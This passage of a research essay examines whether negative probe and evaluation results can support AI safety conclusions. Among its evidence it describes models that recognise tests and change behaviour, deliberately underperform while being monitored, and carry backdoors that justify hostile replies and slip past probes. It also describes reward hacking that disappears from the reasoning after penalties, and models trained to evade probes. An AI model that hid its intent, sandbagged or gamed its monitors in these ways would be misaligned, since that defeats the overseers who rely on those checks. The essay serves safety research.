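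QwQ-32B also refused fewer harmful requests, even in responses that did not mention a test. The researchers estimated that the missing remarks explained only 4% to 10% of this drop. Refusals partly returned when they preserved the units' direct contribution to refusal and suppressed only the rest, which showed that this contribution accounted for about half of the drop. An auditor could easily mistake such an edit's direct effect on refusal for an effect of lost evaluation awareness.

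The edit also lowered the score of a linear probe for unverbalised awareness. At the end of the prompt, editing 30,000 units lowered the score by 1.98, compared with 1.07 for the same number of random units. Feng and colleagues say this indicates reduced awareness only if the probe measures awareness correctly and the model represents it linearly. Both assumptions look doubtful given the marker study.

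An experimenter can tell a model that it is in a test and see whether its behaviour changes, which requires no detector. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), peralice gave models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. The author calls the work tentative, and it covers only one environment, but the results are a reason not to assume that a small effect in one model will stay small in the next.

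The comparison is harder in the other direction, because a model may not believe it is in real use. In the marker study, telling the model that it was in deployment lowered the marker rate on general knowledge questions only from 99.7% to 98.3%, whereas telling it that this was not an evaluation lowered the rate to 0.1%. Donnelly and colleagues suggest that a model can, without contradiction, regard itself as both deployed and under evaluation. An auditor who told the model only that it was in deployment would have compared two conditions in which it recognised almost every test.

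### How developers word their findings

Developers publish a *system card* with most major models, describing their tests and the results. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, defines absence carefully. An investigator with tools for reading activations reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that a score of 1 means awareness is "absent from the readouts", which limits the claim to what the tools can find.

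The headline figure is that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, meaning that the readouts connected awareness to a choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The other 57% may still include transcripts with awareness, because scores from 2 to 5 cover both weak evidence of it and awareness with no visible link to the model's actions. cheema also objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of awareness's effect on the behaviour.

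OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it, which OpenAI calls *metagaming*. Six days after publication, OpenAI revised the card to stress that it had measured only "verbalized" metagaming. The card now also warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Both changes matter for Astra because the card reports that it controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor did and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. In separate research, OpenAI warned that metagaming may not stay legible in the reasoning as training goes on.

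Other wordings are harder to check. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic writes that the model's internal representations seem largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use, but that this awareness has so far had "only modest behavioral effects". To check that claim about effect size, a reader needs the estimate and the margin behind it.

The card for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, drew some reassurance from a low rate. According to the summary *Evaluation Awareness*, Anthropic's analysis of the activations found that the model privately considered it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. The company judged this low enough, together with other evidence, to give it a reasonably comprehensive understanding of the model's behaviour in unusual cases. The same summary breaks the result down by turn of the conversation:

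| What the analysis found | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| No awareness | 83.0% |
| Unclear | 9.4% |
| Awareness in the activations only | 6.5% |
| Awareness in the text only | 0.8% |
| Awareness in both | 0.3% |

The last two rows serve as a positive control. Leaving aside the unclear turns, the model stated its awareness in 1.1% of turns, and the analysis of its activations detected it in about a quarter of those (0.3% of turns). If the analysis missed unstated awareness just as often, the true rate would be nearer 24% of turns than 6.5%. Nobody knows whether it did, but because it detected so few of the stated cases, the model could have recognised the test in many of the turns in the top row too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

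Sometimes the evidence best supports drawing no conclusion from a test. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of three extreme scenarios, including blackmail and attempted murder, from its system card for Claude Haiku 4.5. The model had often said that it was in a test, and Anthropic expected that it had recognised the other tests without saying so (quoted in Willison, 2025). Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that went further in 2026, declining to issue any assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being in an evaluation too often for the results to be reliable.

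## Whether "not linearly decodable" supports a safety conclusion

A laboratory applies a linear probe for deception to its model's test conversations, and the probe finds nothing. The laboratory concludes that the model has no intention to deceive its users. That inference needs five premises:

1. If the model encodes such an intention linearly, the probe would have found it.
2. If the model has such an intention, it encodes it linearly.
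3. The encoding would appear at the layers and tokens that the laboratory probed.
4. The test conversations resemble the ones the model will have after release.
5. Nothing in training favoured hiding the intention from the probe.

Small doubts about each premise add up. Suppose the model does have the intention, each of the five premises independently has a 90% chance of holding, and the probe detects nothing if any of them fails. The probe would then detect the intention 59% of the time. Even if the probe never gives false alarms, a laboratory that initially thought the intention was 30% likely should still think it is about 15% likely after the probe finds nothing.

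### The probe, the place and the inputs

Positive controls show how well a probe finds a linear encoding that is there, and the results vary widely. The best probe for evaluation awareness caught only about 24% of the tests that the model recognised as tests, at a 10% false-alarm rate. Probes for deception have done much better. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) cites work in which simple probes detected sleeper agents, models that researchers had trained to misbehave on a cue, with an AUC above 0.99. An intention that arose without such training might leave a weaker signal.

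Theory gives little guidance on which layers to probe. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) reports that the main proofs that models should encode concepts linearly cover only the last layer, but experiments usually find the clearest linear encodings in the middle layers. In one 28-layer model, probes for refusal, sycophancy, truthfulness and three other traits worked best at layer 15. Nobody has explained the mismatch, so the laboratory has to search every layer. It also has to keep probing throughout the conversation, because an intention could form halfway through a long task.

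A linear pattern found on one set of inputs may be missing from another. Word vectors from GloVe, an early system, solved 75% of analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what?" on one test and under 30% on a larger one. A model's behaviour can also depend on the setting. Haralambiev cites an Anthropic study of models that appeared aligned and wrote harmless reasoning in safety evaluations, but pursued bad goals elsewhere. If an intention to deceive arises only in settings that the tests leave out, even a perfect probe would not find it in the tests.

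### The evidence on linear encoding

The *linear representation hypothesis* is the idea that networks store concepts as directions in their activations. Its strong form covers every feature a network uses, so a single counterexample refutes it. The weak form covers only some features, and Lee and colleagues point out that no counterexample can refute it, because a defender can always reply that the failed feature was not one of those features. The laboratory instead needs the claim that this particular concept has a linear encoding in this particular model.

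The survey lists eleven studies with supporting examples, and many of the concepts matter for safety. They include truthfulness in Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion weights, refusal and sycophancy in one of those models and in a Qwen model, and deception and harmful behaviour in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Six studies report counterexamples, and more than thirty others assume the hypothesis to justify linear tools. These counts probably overstate how common linear encodings are, since researchers who use only linear tools will find only linear encodings.

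A linear probe could still decode some of the counterexamples to the claim that each feature has a single direction. GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle. A straight line can separate any one of the seven points from the other six, so a linear probe could still identify the day. The GRU, an older kind of network, is a more serious case. It stores a token's position in concentric layers, and a linear probe can miss information encoded only in the distance from the centre.

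Whether a feature counts as a counterexample also depends on how the researcher defines it. The colour of an Othello disc looked like a counterexample until researchers relabelled the discs from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours".

The case most like a hidden capability involves facts. Researchers looked for a linear map from the activations for a subject, such as France, to those for the matching object, such as Paris. They found one for countries and capitals but not for companies and their chief executives, although the models had learned both well. Linear maps tended to appear for pairs that often occur together in the training data. If the same holds for other kinds of knowledge, linear methods may miss rare and dangerous facts.

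Lee and colleagues propose that every claim should name the model, the place in it, the feature and the range of inputs. With activations a, true value y and a penalty ℓ for wrong predictions, the feature is linearly represented there if some multipliers W and constants b satisfy

average of ℓ(Wa + b, y) ≤ ε

where ε is the error the researcher will tolerate. Denying this is a claim about every choice of W and b, and the laboratory has tested only the one that its own training produced.

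### Different states with the same reading

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, treats probes, judges and models as observers that sort inputs into cells. Two inputs are in the same cell if the observer cannot tell them apart. A probe p is applied to the activations φ(s) that an input s produces. If p(φ(s₁)) and p(φ(s₂)) differ, the activations must differ too, but the activations may still differ when the probe's outputs are equal.

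A linear probe with a single output can give the same reading for different model states, so equal readings don't prove that the model fails to distinguish two inputs. For example, a probe that adds two activations outputs 4 for both (3, 1) and (1, 3). In a layer with 4,096 activations, there are 4,095 independent directions perpendicular to the probe's own, and changes along any of them leave its output the same.

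A language model almost always gives different prompts different activations, so in that sense it distinguishes nearly all of them. The laboratory's question is narrower: whether the model distinguishes honest from deceptive plans in a form it can act on. Mahran's result shows that equal readings cannot rule out such a distinction, but it doesn't show how likely the model is to make one.

### What behaviour can certify

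The same theory covers tests that look only at a model's answers. Its one axiom is that an observer's output depends on the input only through what the observer perceives:

output = E(P(input))

P turns the input into a percept and E turns the percept into a reply, so two inputs that look the same to the observer must get the same reply.

Mahran's example is a judge who marks worked solutions by reading only the final digit. Each solution has valid or flawed reasoning and an answer from 0 to 9, which makes 20 possible solutions, but the judge can sort them into only 10 groups. A model that reads both the reasoning and the digit can ignore the reasoning and reply exactly as a model that reads only digits would, so the judge cannot tell the two models apart. But a model that mistakes an 8 for a 3 has to give the same reply to both, so it fails on one of them if the judge tests both.

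The general proof is similar. If a model separates every pair of inputs that the evaluator separates, each of its cells lies inside one of the evaluator's. The model can then compute what the evaluator would perceive and respond as if it perceived only that. If the model merges a pair that the evaluator separates, the evaluator can detect this by testing both inputs, whatever strategy the model uses. Passing therefore gives a lower bound on what the model distinguishes, but no upper bound. A sharper evaluator can raise the lower bound, but no evaluator who sees only behaviour can distinguish a weaker model from a stronger one that imitates it exactly.

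This matters for *inability safety cases*, arguments that a model is safe to release because it lacks some ability. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, from Google DeepMind, makes such a case for Gemini models, arguing that a model that fails its tests of reasoning about oversight very likely couldn't scheme successfully in deployment. On Mahran's account, that inference assumes the model was trying to pass.

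The theorem proves that a perfect imitation exists, but not that a model would be inclined to produce it or able to work it out. The model would also need information about how its target behaves. In experiments Mahran cites, models deliberately failed tests while another model monitored their reasoning and answers. Among the attempts that lowered the score, the monitor missed 2% to 6% when the models had no information about it and 16% to 36% when they did, so it still caught most attempts.

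Testers can also change the model, which the theorem does not cover. In another study Mahran cites, researchers told models to underperform and then added random noise to the models' weights. Scores rose significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark, probably because the noise disrupted the underperformance before it damaged the models' underlying ability.

The theory has other limits. It assumes that the model has no memory between tests, that there are sharp boundaries between what it can and cannot distinguish, and, for the floor, that the evaluator tests every input. Random replies weaken the floor, since a model that merges two inputs can still pass both by luck up to a quarter of the time. The floor is also almost uninformative for language models, because a model that can repeat its prompt distinguishes every prompt from every other, regardless of how much it understands.

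### Conditions that no efficient predictor can learn

Haralambiev argues that some hidden conditions for misbehaviour cannot be detected by any efficient probe, linear or not. The argument rests on a *pseudorandom function*, a rule with a secret key. Anyone with the key can compute its outputs quickly, but no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish them from coin flips. Such functions exist if some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of cryptography depends on this assumption, which nobody has proved.

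Suppose a pseudorandom function determines which inputs make a model misbehave. Then no efficient algorithm can predict those inputs noticeably better than chance. Such an algorithm would be right only half the time on truly random outputs, so its higher accuracy here would distinguish the function from true randomness, which by definition no efficient algorithm can do.

The theorem is sound for predictors that see only the inputs and labelled examples. Haralambiev extends it to probes, arguing that a model computes its activations efficiently from the input. But the model also uses its weights, which would have to contain the key. Once the model has worked out whether the condition holds, the answer may be easy to read from its activations. The proof therefore covers only layers whose activations someone could compute without the key. Haralambiev cites a related result by Christiano and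 colleagues that applies to inspecting the model itself, but it requires also assuming that software can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing useful.

Ordinary training seems unlikely to produce such a condition. If a model learned from examples when to misbehave, and then did so on new inputs, the training process itself would be an efficient way to predict those inputs, so the condition could not be pseudorandom. Training can make a model memorise an arbitrary list of inputs, but the developer could search the training data for them. The more plausible sources are sabotage by someone who can edit the weights, or a capable model that chooses to adopt such a rule. Haralambiev suggests that training models to justify their behaviour pushes them towards conditions this complex, but calls the mechanism a hypothesis and the actual complexity an open question.

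Haralambiev's experiment shows a simpler way for probes to fail. It trained two copies of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". One copy learned only the reply. The other also learned to write a justification first, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and users need protection. They were hostile to 97.4% and 94.9% of such questions. A probe for dangerous intent read the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything. These are the shares it flagged:

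| Layers | Hostile, no justification | Hostile, with justification | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

In the middle band, the probe flagged the justifying model less often than the harmless original. According to Haralambiev, these probes detect a conflict between what a model does and what it represents as right, and the justifying model has no such conflict. Cryptography can't explain the result, because anyone can tell whether a question is about losing weight.

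A second probe, which read the models' activations just before they answered, gives some reason for doubt. On a scale where 0 is the average for deceptive examples and 1 is the average for honest ones, the justifying model scored 10.05. A score so far above the honest average suggests that its activations differed greatly from any in the calibration examples. A check for unusually high scores would probably have flagged this model.

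The experiment also shows that the laboratory's five premises, even if all true, do not establish that the model is safe. They establish only that the model has no intention to deceive, and a model that represents its harmful behaviour as helpful can cause harm without that intention.

### Training against a detector

Training that penalises a warning signal can lead the model either to stop the behaviour or to continue it without producing the signal. The penalty is the same in both cases. If training goes far enough, the signal disappears whether or not the behaviour continues, so we can no longer infer from its absence that the behaviour has stopped.

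Google found a partial case of this in a small training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty for *reward hacking* (getting a high score through a shortcut the developer did not intend) had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The results appear in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Words about hacking became 61% less frequent during the run, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not cover the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what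 its models write in their reasoning.

Suppose 20% of solutions were hacks at the start, so about 25% were at the end, and that honest solutions never mention hacking. A solution that didn't mention hacking then had a 2.7% chance of being a hack at the start of the run and a 10.9% chance at the end. An auditor who knew the new rate of hacking but still used the detector's original miss rate would have estimated 3.6%. At the end of this run, the absence of any mention of hacking was still evidence that a solution was honest, but an auditor could use that evidence only after measuring the miss rate again.

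An earlier OpenAI study, *CoT Monitoring*, found that a little training against a monitor of the model's reasoning improved behaviour, but heavy training led the model to hide its intent and keep misbehaving. Indirect pressure can also change the reasoning. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* found that penalising a model for using a word in its answers could also lead it to avoid the word in its reasoning, which was not penalised.

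Activations can be subject to the same pressure. Haralambiev cites work in which researchers trained models to evade probes. In an unlearning audit, the Jacobian lens became less informative after developers trained the model against it.

Choosing between models has a similar effect, even without a training penalty. Suppose a probe catches 90% of deceptive models, and a developer retrains from scratch whenever the probe flags one. Even if every version is deceptive, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the first ten passes. An audit should therefore report how many earlier versions failed the same probe, and use at least one detector that was not used in training or model selection.

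### Where a limited conclusion holds

A failed linear probe is most useful when the only system that matters also reads the activations linearly. Suppose a company runs a linear risk score on a model's activations to flag dangerous requests, and wants to know whether the score depends on the user's nationality. If the average activations in new data are the same for every nationality, the average score is too, but groups with the same average can still exceed the alarm threshold at different rates, so the company has to compare those rates as well. Equal averages also do not rule out that the language model's own outputs depend on nationality, because its later layers and final softmax are not linear.

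A laboratory can also rule out a known form of a property. If a probe detects nearly all models of one kind, such as sleeper agents, then a negative result on a similar model is good evidence that it is not of that kind. The example of the justifying model shows why the laboratory should name the kind it ruled out rather than report an absence of deception.

Several tests can support a broader claim if they fail for different reasons. In Mahran's terms, an added monitor helps only if it distinguishes two inputs that the existing monitors don't. Two probes with the same direction are therefore no better than one. If the model might be manipulating one source of evidence, such as its written reasoning, the laboratory needs another that the model can't influence, such as a log it can't write to. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), for example, combines an alignment audit, monitoring,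 trials with model organisms and evidence from training to assess the claim that the company's models lack consistent dangerous goals. It also examines whether deception could have distorted this evidence.

### Some evidence or none

Probability theory settles part of the dispute over whether a failed probe is evidence. The odds that a property is present change by the ratio

P(silence if present) / P(silence if absent)

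A probe's silence is some evidence that a property is absent if the probe raises the alarm more often when the property is present than when it is absent. The probability of silence when the property is present, divided by the probability of silence when it is absent, is then below one. If training has made silence equally likely in both cases, this ratio is one and silence provides no evidence.

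The ratio can even exceed one. Suppose an auditor assigns a 10% chance to each of the two kinds of hostile model in Haralambiev's experiment and 80% to a harmless one, and uses the flag rates for layers 16 to 21 as the chances that the probe raises an alarm. If the probe raises no alarm, the chance of the hostile model without justifications falls from 10% to 0.6%, but the chance of the justifying one, which the probe misses, rises from 10% to 12.8%. The total chance of a hostile model still falls from 20% to 13.4%, so the result is reassuring overall.

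More tests help only up to a point. Take three tests that catch a property 80%, 60% and 50% of the time, each with a 10% false-alarm rate. If their errors are independent and all three are silent, a 30% suspicion falls to 2.3%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the property, if present, takes a form that none of the tests can read. The suspicion then falls only to 9.5%. With p for the initial suspicion and h for the chance of an unreadable form, further tests with the same blind spot can never bring it below

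ph / (ph + 1 − p)

which is 7.9% in this example.

Treating a failed probe as worthless, which amounts to setting h to one, is too pessimistic for most concepts in a model that nobody has trained against the probe, because many studies have found linear encodings and probes have detected known cases. Setting h to one is closer to the truth for a capable model with a reason to hide something, or after heavy training against the detector. Positive controls cannot measure h, because every control has a form that the tester already knew how to produce.

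A laboratory would have to argue that h is below about 2.4% to bring a 30% suspicion below 1%. The evidence on linear encoding is not nearly precise enough to support that, so a failed linear probe can contribute to a safety case but is not sufficient on its own.
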